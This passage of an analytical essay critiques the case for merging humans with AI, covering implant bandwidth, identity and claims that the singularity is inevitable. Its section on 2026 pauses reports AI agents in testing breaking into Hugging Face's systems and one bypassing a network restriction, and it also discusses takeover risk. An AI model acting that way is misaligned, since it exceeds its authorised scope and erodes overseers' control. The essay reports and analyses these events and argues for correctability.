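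Typing and speech are further behind. Participants who imagined moving their fingers over a digital keyboard reached 40 words per minute, and Neuralink hopes to reach 140, the speed of conversation, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). A different implant let one of its two users type 22 words per minute with 1.6% of the words wrong, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026).

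To produce speech, Neuralink records signals from the brain areas that control the mouth, tongue and vocal cords, and its software converts them into speech sounds and then words. Ta Nea's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026) describes how Kenneth Shock, who has the paralysing disease ALS, trained the system first by speaking aloud, then by mouthing words, and finally by imagining them without moving. The computer then spoke in a copy of his own voice, though Neuralink acknowledged that speed and accuracy were still problems. By November, another report described a participant in the same trial phoning his wife and giving orders to Grok, an AI agent. CHIP's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) cautions that Neuralink tested these features on one participant and published no figures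 for their speed or accuracy.

A man who made headlines for connecting his brain to AI had used a brain device to dictate to a chatbot without using his mouth. That is wonderful for someone who cannot speak, but the headline makes it sound like the merger that Musk promised. All these devices carry signals out of the brain, and none of them gives its user a better memory or a new ability to reason.

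The timing in premise 4 looks poor even on the proponents' own dates. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). For about sixteen years, machines would match or exceed people who had not yet finished merging with them. Kurzweil expects the merger to happen gradually over those years, but so far there are only a few dozen trial patients in a world of eight billion people.

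### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024) concluded in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people perceive, think and act at about ten bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so ten bits per second means picking one of 1,024 (2¹⁰) equally likely possibilities every second. They ran no new experiment but gathered measurements from most of a century, and The Transmitter describes the article as a commentary.

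One of their examples is an advanced typist, who types 120 words per minute, or ten characters per second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when they copy random characters, which suggests that their fingers don't limit their speed.

People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded provide a better test because they study the cube before they start solving it. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or roughly 65 bits. A record holder took in the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second, while hardly moving. Such experts spend about as long studying the cube as solving it. If slow hands were the bottleneck, solving should take much longer than studying.

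The table compares some of Zheng and Meister's figures with figures for implants. The two implant typing rates assume one bit per character, as Zheng and Meister do.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Tetris, top rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| StarCraft, professional player | 10 |
| Memorizing a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
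| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognizing objects | 30–50 |
| Implant, typing at 22 words per minute | about 1.8 |
| Implant, typing at 40 words per minute | about 3.3 |
| Implant, record for cursor control | 11.32 |

The cursor figure isn't strictly comparable with the typing ones, because a cursor test counts choices among targets on a screen, whereas most letters in an English sentence are easy to guess. Ten is also a rough figure, since several of the activities run three to five times faster. All the activities are tasks with some standard of correctness, which leaves out things like dancing and dreaming.

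Being wrong by a factor of five would hardly help Musk's argument, though. A message that a machine could send in one second at a terabit per second would take a person about 3,200 years at 10 bits per second, and more than 600 years at 50. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, recorded in 2024, Musk guessed that implants would reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and maybe a megabit within five years. At a megabit per second, the message would take eleven and a half days, but reaching that speed would require the record of October 2026 to rise about 88,000-fold.

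Musk has complained that "you just can't communicate through your fingers". Zheng and Meister think he has fallen for an illusion. A person could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so it feels as though she could have them all at once. But they come one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and that he could use a telephone instead.

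One of Musk's own figures also supports this. *Human–AI symbiosis*, on the unofficial site Musk Wiki, quotes him as saying that a person averages less than one bit per second over a day. If people can type at ten bits per second but average less than one, they go most of the day without using the speed they already have.

A faster link would still give paralysed people back the speed that others have. It might also save the fraction of a second that a healthy person needs to move a finger, which is why Musk expects a player with an implant to beat professional gamers. But shortening the delay before each decision reaches the computer does not by itself let a person make more decisions per second. More bandwidth into the brain would probably add even less, since each optic nerve can already carry up to about 100 megabits per second, and the brain discards nearly all of that data.

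### The reply from the implant makers

Even Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, says in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that such low rates seem to upend stories of transcendence through brain interfaces. If behaviour runs below 100 bits per second, he notes, a 1959 modem could transmit everything a person decides to do.

He defends fast implants on other grounds. A device has to record brain activity in great detail to find the few bits that matter, much as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a short number plate. People also want more from an implant than completed tasks. Someone who has lost her sight wants to see her children's faces, not just hear them described. These are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but they give no reason to think an implant would help a healthy person keep up with a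 superintelligent machine.

Paradromics' other replies are weaker. Its *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential* calculates that describing a body's posture takes about 465 bits per second (14 joint groups with ten positions each, sampled ten times a second) and argues that a brain limited to ten bits per second could not manage daily life. But Zheng and Meister apply that limit only to the "inner brain", which makes decisions, and not to the "outer brain", which handles enormous streams of sensation and movement. Paradromics also advertises a benchmark of more than 200 bits per second for its own implant, but this measures how much information the device collects, not how fast its user can choose.

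All the measurements so far come from ordinary brains, and a brain linked directly to a machine might learn to do better. Studies of people with implants will test this over the next few years. If participants reach 100 bits per second on tasks where healthy people manage ten, that would be strong evidence against Zheng and Meister's explanation, whereas a record of 11.32 bits per second is roughly what they would predict.

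Kurzweil has a better answer, because he proposed expanding the brain as well as speeding up its connection to machines. In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, Kurzweil (2001) recommended tiny robots that would communicate wirelessly with neurons throughout the brain and supply "many trillions of new interneuronal connections". The figure of ten bits per second describes the current human brain, so it cannot refute a plan to build a bigger one. But such a merger goes far beyond anything in trials, and it makes premises 5 and 6 much harder to defend.

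### Which part would be in charge?

Kurzweil agreed with Hawking that linking brains to computers was "reasonable, desirable and inevitable", but added that even this would keep pace with AI for only a couple more decades, until around mid-century. Eventually, he wrote, a hybrid brain would be 99.999…% nonbiological, "so the biological portion becomes pretty trivial". If control means that the part people are born with stays in charge, Kurzweil has more or less conceded that this part won't matter much.

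A small, slow part can steer a large, fast one, as a driver steers a lorry far stronger than she is. If Zheng and Meister are right, a slow inner brain directs a very fast outer one in every person. A defender of merging could say that an implant just adds another fast layer for the inner brain to direct.

A lorry doesn't decide where to go, but an artificial layer clever enough to compete with superintelligent machines would also be clever enough to decide which options its user sees. Imagine that Anna's implant drafts a million answers to a business offer and shows her the best eight. Her choice among the eight conveys three bits of information. The implant has already rejected the other 999,992, for reasons she may not be able to follow. She would probably still feel in charge, because she made every final decision.

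Competition would make this worse. A hybrid that consults its human part is slower than one that doesn't, and slower than a separate machine with no human part. Vinge expected competitors to drop safety rules for much the same reason. Merging also doesn't get rid of the separate machines. If a company loses control of a superintelligent system, a person with an implant is in as much danger as people without one.

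People with implants would depend on the manufacturer, even though Musk told Axios that he wanted "a sort of democratization of intelligence", so that nobody would have a monopoly on it. The manufacturer writes the software, sends the updates and can go out of business. Zheng and Meister mention blind patients who still have abandoned hardware in their eyes because the companies that made it have closed.

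Kurzweil replies that the machine part would not be alien, because all of this intelligence derives from human intelligence. He wrote that people can therefore shape it to reflect their values, "if only we could achieve a consensus on what those are", which is a large condition. The reply has some merit, because a mind that starts as a person probably starts with recognizably human values, whereas a machine built from scratch might not. But it replaces control by people with the hope that whatever ends up in control will resemble them. Someone might well accept that, but it falls short of premise 6.

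### Would it still be you?

Susan Schneider thinks that merging with AI might kill the person who tries it. In Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an excerpt from her book *Artificial You*, she argues that if microchips can't be conscious, replacing the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness would leave something that behaves like a person but experiences nothing. Even if chips can be conscious, the person who exists after enough changes may be somebody else.

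Whether a person could survive merging with a machine depends on what a person is. According to one theory, she is essentially her memories and overall psychological make-up, and could in principle move to silicon. This would be impossible if, as a second theory has it, she is her living brain and body. According to a third, there is no self to survive or die. Someone who believes this might still want to create superintelligent successors, but she could hardly recommend merging as a way to save herself.

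Kurzweil holds a version of the psychological theory that Schneider calls patternism. He compares himself to the pattern that water makes rushing past rocks in a stream. The water changes every instant but the pattern stays, just as the matter in his body changes while he remains. (He exaggerates when he says that neurons replace all their molecules within a month, since the DNA in most of them lasts a lifetime, but the comparison doesn't depend on that claim.) If the pattern is what makes him the same person over time, running it on a computer should preserve him.

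Schneider's answer comes from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up in the new body, but he gets up from the scanner in the old one, still dying, while the android goes off to live as Jake. Both have the same pattern, so patternism implies that both are Jake, but they are two individuals and only one of them can be Jake. Schneider concludes that having Jake's pattern is not enough to make someone Jake.

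A patternist could add that a person must follow a continuous path through space and time. Jake would then be the man who got up from the scanner, but this condition also rules out uploading as a way to survive, because the android's path begins somewhere else. I find it hard to see how an advocate of uploading can avoid this problem without accepting that one person can become two.

Gradual replacement avoids the problem of the duplicate, at least at first. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Anna's brain each month with circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did. After the first operation she remembers her childhood and laughs at the same jokes, so it would be odd to say that she had died. The same seems true after the second. After a hundred months none of the original tissue remains, but if Anna survived each operation, she apparently survived the whole replacement.

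Arguments of this form can mislead, however. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet eventually there is no heap. Survival might also be lost gradually. Suppose, too, that the surgeons have kept every piece of tissue alive and now reassemble the old brain. Two people then claim to be Anna, one with her original brain and one with an unbroken history of waking up as her. This is the duplication problem again, and each theory implies that a different one of them is Anna.

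This thought experiment also leaves out enhancement, which the merger argument requires. The circuits copy Anna's brain exactly, so at the end she is no more intelligent than before and no better able to keep up with AI. Enhancement would change the pattern. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider imagines adding a chip for working memory, years later another for a connection to the internet, and then more and more. "At what point will you even be you?" she asks. Patternism does little to ease this worry, because it implies that a big enough change to the pattern threatens the person's survival.

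Patternists can reply that ordinary life changes the pattern too. A woman of forty thinks very differently from the child she was at four, but we don't think the child died. If enhancement is slow enough and the person at each stage remembers the previous one, it might be more like growing up than like dying. This is probably their best reply, and it works well for modest enhancements. It is less convincing for a mind that is 99.999% new, in which the original Anna might survive mainly as a set of memories.

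Schneider argues that enhancement could kill people without anybody noticing, since the person who wakes up would insist that everything went well. She hasn't shown that it does kill anyone, and she doesn't claim to. How much the risk of dying this way should matter depends on the alternative. Jake had little to lose by taking a doubtful chance of survival because he was going to die anyway, but a healthy thirty-year-old has far more.

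### Which premises are indispensable

The argument needs only a weaker version of premise 1. Machines would have to surpass people only at the kinds of work that bring power, such as research, persuasion and strategy. The argument does need premise 2, because if people can refrain from building such machines, they can avoid the danger without merging with them. Altman ended his essay by calling for worldwide coordination, and governments that could coordinate a merger might also be able to coordinate a delay.

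The argument needs premise 6 if the worry in premise 3 is about losing control, but premise 6 has the least evidence of any premise. If the worry is only about falling behind at work, the argument can do without premise 6. Merging is then only a way to keep up at work, so a warning of extinction doesn't support it, and a good chatbot on an ordinary screen might do as well.

Anyone who wants to merge in order to survive needs premise 5. Someone who is content with worthy successors could drop it, but she should then tell her audience that she is recommending successors.

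Premises 4, 5 and 6 also have to hold for the same kind of merger. Phones are available now and don't change their owners' identities, but they don't give anyone control over a superintelligence. Current implants require surgery but are otherwise much the same. Deeper mergers that might make a person think faster don't exist yet, and they put the person's identity and control in doubt.

Even if all six premises were true, the conclusion would not quite follow. Hawking, Musk and Altman treat merging as the way to avoid a takeover, but showing that it is the best way would require comparing it with other remedies, such as building the machines so that people can correct them and switch them off, or passing laws about who may build them.

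## Claims that the singularity is inevitable

The argument for merging with machines fails if people can decline to build machines more intelligent than themselves, so it depends on the singularity being inevitable. Calling the singularity inevitable involves three claims: a trend has held so far, it will continue, and nobody can change it. Good records are enough to check whether the trend has held. Showing that it will continue requires a reason to think its causes will persist, and showing that nobody can change it requires evidence about what companies and governments can do.

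In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil uses a parable to show how deceptive exponential growth is. A man wants to stay at home to make sure that lily pads don't cover his lake. The pads double every few days, but for months he sees only tiny patches, so he takes his family on holiday while they cover less than 1% of the water. Seven doublings multiply their area by 128, and he returns to a covered lake and dead fish. The parable does show how deceptive exponential growth is, but the doubling has to end once the lake is full, and the owner could have pulled up the pads if he had stayed at home.

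Popular accounts seldom distinguish between these claims. *Kurzweil's law* (2001), a press profile, announces a book that will argue that accelerating change is "unstoppable". Kurzweil writes that an earlier book of his presented a future "headed inevitably toward machines greatly exceeding human intelligence". In 2024 he said that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity".

### The law of accelerating returns

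Kurzweil bases his confidence on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Information technologies get exponentially cheaper, he argues, because each advance makes it easier to design the next one. In his 2005 book, he adds that as computers became more cost-effective, people invested more in improving them, which raised the growth rate itself. To stress the law's importance, Kurzweil (2001) promised $40 trillion to anyone who read and understood his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, and a heading in the 2005 book offered $80 trillion.

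In 2005 Ray Kurzweil estimated that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade. If the rate was 1 unit a year in 2000, it would be 2 by 2010, 4 by 2020 and 1,024 by 2100. Multiplying the rate at the end of each decade by ten years and adding the results gives 20,460, close to the 20,000 years of progress he expected from the twenty-first century. A continuous calculation gives about 15,000. But nobody has a unit for progress, so it is hard to say what would prove the estimate wrong.

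The price of computing is much easier to check. By Kurzweil's count, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote the 2024 book as it did in 2005, after inflation. That is about 13.5 doublings, or one about every 16 months if they took the 18 years to 2023, where his graph ends. This is very fast growth, and good evidence that a trend has held. However, in 2005 he had put the doubling time for information technologies at about a year and expected growth to speed up. Eighteen yearly doublings would have multiplied computing power per dollar by about 262,000, so growth on this measure has fallen short of his forecast by a factor of more than 20.

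Ray Kurzweil uses technological trends to predict human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in about 2045. He expects AI to pass the Turing test by 2029, which means holding a typed conversation that a judge can't tell from a person's.

### Which events go on the curve

Kurzweil also claims that the acceleration began billions of years before computers. He plots events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web on logarithmic scales, where each equal step multiplies the value by ten. The horizontal axis shows how long ago an event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event. The points lie close to a straight line, and the time between events falls from two billion years, between the origin of life and the next event, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the Web.

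Critics object that the line depends on which events Kurzweil selected. He anticipated this and combined fifteen lists of key events, including those of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, which gave roughly the same line. That is a fair answer to the charge that he picked the points himself, but everyone who compiles such a list may give more space to recent events, and combining lists wouldn't correct a bias they share. A modern author, for example, will probably list the telephone and the personal computer separately but cover a hundred thousand years of prehistory with a single entry on stone tools.

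Some of the apparent acceleration also comes from the graph's axes. A gap of 1,000 years cannot follow an event that happened 100 years ago, so the highest possible point gets lower as the graph approaches the present. The points could still form many other patterns below that limit.

Two of the fifteen lists carry the name of Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster. He also condensed the lists into 28 milestones, which Kurzweil prints as further support. But Modis became one of Kurzweil's harshest critics. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he accused Kurzweil of "pseudo-science" and pointed out that the exponential curve implies more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. Much happened in AI in 2025, but the year's developments hardly compare with those of a century that produced antibiotics, nuclear weapons and the computer.

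If other events are chosen, progress even seems to slow down. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) compared his own life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics, while child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80%. Nordmann, a philosopher born in 1956, thought he had seen much less change. One reader commented beneath the article that his list is just as selective as Kurzweil's, and another replied with a very long list of changes since about 1957. There is no agreed list of events for measuring progress in general, so neither man can show in this way that it is speeding up or slowing down.

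### Whether the curve goes on

Even a trend that anyone can verify may stop. Modis argues that exponential growth in nature always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off at a ceiling. The standard formula is

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and a sets the steepness. Long before the midpoint, this is nearly identical to an exponential. When growth has covered a fraction p of the way to the ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by p/(1 − p). At 13% of the ceiling the difference is only 15%, and at 50% the exponential is twice as high.

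Someone with only early data on growth can't tell whether there is a ceiling or where it might be. Modis illustrates this, perhaps unintentionally, with two S-curves for world population. The curve he fits to twentieth-century data stays below 10 billion until 2100, while the one he fits to data since the time of Christ has a ceiling of 1,750 billion, around the year 2700.

Kurzweil accepts that each technology has its own S-curve but expects a new technology to take over when the old one slows, as transistors took over from earlier components. Modis replies that successive small S-curves form a larger one, which also levels off. He may eventually be right, but he is not very good at predicting where growth will stop. He thought that internet use in the United States had stopped growing at 72% of the population, but it has since risen far above that level.

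Extrapolation failed in the other direction for brain–computer interfaces. According to Nordmann, patients could send 2 bits per minute to a computer in 2002 and 40 in 2006. A calculation in the draft minutes of a workshop suggested that, if progress continued at a similar rate, they might communicate at about the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann was rightly sceptical. Neuralink's record of October 2026, 11.32 bits per second, is about 680 bits per minute. The rate grew 20-fold in four years and then about 17-fold in the next twenty, though the tasks are not strictly comparable.

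People who agree that a trend will continue can still get very different dates from it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. It estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 13.9 times as long, so reaching that horizon would take about 3.8 doublings. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) gave three doubling times, depending on how far back the data go.

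| Data used | Doubling time in days | Days to a 167-hour horizon | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 88.6 | 337 | January 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 | 497 | June 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196.5 | 746 | February 2028 |

Changing the starting year shifts the date by more than a year, even though every row assumes that growth never slows. The calculation only shows how sensitive the dates are to this choice, which a documentary would probably never mention, and none of them is a forecast. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%, and it calls any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

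### Do audiences underestimate exponential growth?

Kurzweil thinks that people reject his forecasts because they take an "intuitive linear" view and assume that change will continue at its present pace. Experiments give him some support. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of exponential growth*, showed people exponential growth in numbers or graphs and asked them to extrapolate it. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them didn't help.

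Lammers, Crusius and Gast had more success with explanation in a later experiment, *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020). They studied Americans in March 2020, when the virus was spreading fast. Many thought its growth was roughly linear. Participants warned about this mistake gave better estimates and became more supportive of social distancing.

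A viewer who hears that computing power doubles every year or two may well underestimate how much change that implies. But when participants in an experiment continue a series of numbers, there is a correct answer because the experimenter has decided that the growth continues. There is no such guarantee for AI. The coronavirus result also counts against using an exponential curve to argue for acceptance, because people who understood the curve better were more willing to act to slow the growth.

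### Kurzweil's 2029 and current forecasts

Kurzweil deserves credit for his prediction of human-level AI by 2029. Many critics found his timeline absurdly optimistic in 2005, but that date now looks fairly ordinary. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus listed community estimates on either side of it, August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

Other forecasters expect a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median dates for AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median was 2050 for its expert panel and 2047 for people with strong forecasting records, assuming such AI arrives before 2100. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating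 progress. These forecasts do not support Kurzweil's 2045 date for the merger, although 2047 is close to it, because they concern the work machines can do, not the connection of machines to human brains.

Kurzweil's general record is harder to judge. Scientific American's *The Immortal Ambitions of Ray Kurzweil*, a review of *Transcendent Man*, reports that he rated about 86% of his own predictions correct. The reviewer also checked them and reached "a rather different assessment". When someone at a screening asked Kurzweil for a mistake, he named self-driving cars, then said they would arrive in a few more years.

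### "If and then"

An audience can come to believe in the singularity without seeing a curve of technological progress. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) criticised sentences that begin with a possible technology and continue with a consequence that demands attention now. In the first half of such a sentence, the technology might never exist, but by the second half the speaker is treating it as a fact, because otherwise there would be no urgent problem to discuss.

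One of Nordmann's examples concerns ageing. It is reasonable to say that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Some enthusiasts shorten this to the claim that anyone who questions the research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed. They drop the "if" without providing evidence that ageing can be conquered.

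Kaku's television episode gives a milder example when he asks what will happen to people who can't afford brain enhancements. A viewer who starts to worry about fairness has already assumed that the enhancements will be on sale. Nordmann thinks opponents make the same mistake, because condemning a future in detail also makes it seem real. This describes de Garis in the *Horizon* film well.

The conversation could instead follow the example of climate change. When people heard that continued warming might put the Netherlands under water, they asked whether the trend was real and whether anyone could stop it. Nordmann observes that nobody called for an ethics of living under the sea.

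But he goes too far in dismissing the "if" itself as incredible. He objected to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption". That remark looks quite sensible now. An unlikely danger can also be worth preparing for, which is why people insure their houses, but they can prepare for it without talking as though it were certain.

### Musk's advice to enjoy the ride

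Nordmann also quoted a *Guardian* headline from the 2000s that described the race to re-engineer humans as having "no stop-button". Musk used the same image in a July 2026 interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of *The Economist*. In the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he predicts that AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. He thinks people are unlikely to be in control in ten years, because nobody would expect chimpanzees to be in charge of humans.

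Beddoes reminded Musk that he had once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%. Musk agreed that the risk is not zero but said he couldn't see any way to stop AI's momentum. He said people probably shouldn't press a stop button even if they had one, because he thinks the most likely result is abundance for everyone. Beddoes suggested that he now considered AI's advance inevitable and was hoping for the best. "Yes, pretty much," he said. "Let's enjoy the ride is my philosophy at this point."

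Musk gives two reasons here: nobody can stop AI, and the most likely outcome is good. The second matters only if someone can stop AI, and it is a poor argument when the alternative is extinction. With eight billion people alive, a 10 to 20% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 800 million to 1.6 billion lives. Delay would also do harm, for instance if AI would have cured diseases in the meantime. Whether to delay AI would depend on how much doing so reduced the risk, which Musk doesn't discuss in this exchange.

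Beddoes also asked whether he would board one of his rockets if it had the same chance of killing him. According to the transcript, he replied, "Yes, but you can't do anything about it," although a passenger could choose not to board.

Musk said that even if he wanted to stop AI, he couldn't. That is probably true of him alone, but it doesn't mean that all the leading companies, or the governments that regulate them, couldn't stop it together. He also recalled that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and had unintentionally accelerated AI, which he took to show that "all roads lead to acceleration". But in that example, one person's decision changed the pace. He concluded that he could either be sad or "join the club". Founders who join for this reason add to AI's momentum, which makes it seem more unstoppable to the next founder.

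In the same interview, Musk proposed ways to make AI safer. Fortune (2026) reports that he wants the leading companies to hold a call every few weeks about safety and security. According to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, he would also give them a week or two to inspect each other's models before release. It is consistent to believe that people can steer AI but not stop it, but someone who believes this has more useful advice to give than to enjoy the ride. The Economist notes that his choice to look on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests". He had expressed a similar attitude before. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reported that Musk would want to be there to see it even if AI turned out badly for humanity.

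Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026), which covered the interview, put "AI is inevitable" in quotation marks in its headline, although in the exchange about enjoying the ride Beddoes used the word and Musk only agreed. Il Foglio (2026) reported this correctly. The Advanced Television article also repeated Musk's advice to enjoy the ride without mentioning any chance of extinction. In 2017 Musk had concluded from the danger that people should connect their brains to machines. In this interview he concludes that they should enjoy themselves. Both conclusions depend on nobody being able to stop the machines.

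### The pauses of 2026

Within weeks of the interview, companies did stop some of their work. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful behaviour) for two weeks. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

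In September, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got around a network restriction and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company said it would also pause all other training in which its most capable models use tools until it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

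These decisions show that a single company can stop for a few weeks, contrary to the claim that nobody can. There are older precedents for slowing a whole technology. Modis, for example, credits intense public criticism with slowing the growth of nuclear power, though he suspects the critics were "puppets" of deeper social forces.

The case for inevitability is stronger when applied to the whole industry. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped only some activities, after accidents, and planned to resume them. Their rivals carried on. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, within a week of OpenAI's wider pause. The day before, Donald Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI, so American companies had little reason to expect their government to stop everyone at once.

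Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed something in between. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. That commitment doesn't oblige either company to slow down, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. The companies may well fail to agree, but that depends on the choices of a fairly small number of executives and politicians, and a film that tells viewers nobody can stop AI ignores those choices.

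## Religious language, science fiction and pictures of thinking machines

A decision about whether to pause a training run is hard to dramatize, so popular accounts of AI tend to use prophecy, film plots and pictures of robots deep in thought. Each adds something to a factual claim, such as that people may lose control of advanced AI, and the addition can mislead an audience even if the claim is true. However, researchers have measured far fewer of these effects than critics assert.

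### Demons and apocalypses

In October 2014 Musk told an audience at MIT that with AI people are "summoning the demon". He compared developers to the man in the story who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon, but fails. The factual claim is that the builders of a powerful AI system may wrongly think they can control it. The demon image also suggests malice, which a machine wouldn't need to be dangerous. Musk's comparison gives no reason why control would fail, whereas Vinge's comparison with a fast-thinking prisoner does. To Musk's credit, his story includes a person who chose to summon the demon, while the advertisements for *Transcendent Man* and *The Singularity* name nobody who builds AI.

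Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argues in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec follow the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. An apocalypse in this sense is a revelation about a coming new world, and disaster is only part of it. Its author divides the world into good and bad, feels alienated from the present world, and expects a perfect one to replace it, where the saved will live in glorified bodies. In Geraci's reading, Moravec and Kurzweil put the machine mind on the good side and the forgetful, mortal body on the bad side. Technological progress, rather than God, guarantees the new world, and people enter it by uploading their minds. Geraci also argues that such promises help win prestige and money for research.

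His account helps explain why a warning and an invitation to merge fit together so easily. In an apocalypse, the same event ends the old world and rescues the faithful, so a reader's main concern is to be among the rescued. A message that combines the warning with the invitation can have the same structure, in which ordinary humanity ends and those who merge carry on.

*Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism* (2019) draws on the anthropologist Beth Singler's fieldwork, online and in person, among groups interested in the singularity and among transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits. She found both hope and despair about the future they predict. Those who despair expect something like an apocalypse without a heaven, which only half fits Geraci's pattern.

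Geraci and Singler studied the people who write and talk this way. They did not test whether audiences who hear AI called a demon become more frightened, or less willing to regulate AI, than those who hear the same claim in plain language, though such effects are plausible.

Resembling religion doesn't make a claim false, although people who mock the singularity as "the rapture of the nerds" often suggest that it does. People use religious language for things that seem enormous, including some that really are, such as the atomic bomb. Robert Oppenheimer named the first test of the bomb Trinity and later said that it had reminded him of a line from Hindu scripture.

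A better version of the argument is that prophecies of the world's imminent end have a terrible record, and that anyone who longs to escape death has a motive to believe whoever promises it. If Kurzweil would believe in uploading whether or not it was possible, his confidence is no evidence that it is. This is a good reason to discount enthusiasm, but not to discount evidence that would exist without it. When a message combines an offer with a warning, the argument therefore counts more against the offer. The offer includes much of what religions promise and gets little support from today's implants, whereas the warning rests partly on events such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which happened regardless of what anyone hoped or feared.

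### Hopes and fears from fiction

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They sorted the hopes and fears they found into four pairs. The examples in the last column come from the accounts of the singularity discussed earlier.

| Hope | Paired fear | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: a much longer life | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | Kurzweil on uploading; Schneider's doubt that the same person would survive |
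| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | Musk on abundance; his fear that people will be "useless, or like a pet" |
| Gratification: machines that fulfil desires | Alienation: people no longer need each other | Altman on being close friends with a chatbot |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: machines turn on people | Vinge's reviewer on an enhanced elite; de Garis on artilects |

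Cave and Dihal think that whether a hope for AI turns into the corresponding fear depends on who has control. For example, a machine that does all of a worker's job gives her a life of ease if she decides what happens next, but makes her redundant if her employer decides.

People who recommend merging with machines usually take their warning from the second or fourth pair, for example that machines may rise up, and their offer from the first, that merging may bring immortality. They tend to leave out the fear paired with that offer, which is that people may lose their identity and the merged person might be somebody else.

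*"Scary Robots"* (2019), by Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan, measured how a nationally representative sample in Britain reacted to all eight ideas. Only two, an easier life and a longer one, produced more excitement than concern. Respondents also felt they had no control over how AI develops. The survey measured reactions to short descriptions, so it can't show that films caused the worries.

In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) report on interviews with 25 academics in the summer of 2020 about which AI stories dominate. The interviewees mentioned *The Terminator* most, followed by *2001: A Space Odyssey*, with its murderous computer, HAL. They thought hopeful stories were either too optimistic or made AI seem magical. Frightening stories showed threats either to the whole species or to individuals' jobs and safety. Several interviewees noted that these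 films often don't show the designers, programmers and operators, so the conflict seems to be between humans and machines.

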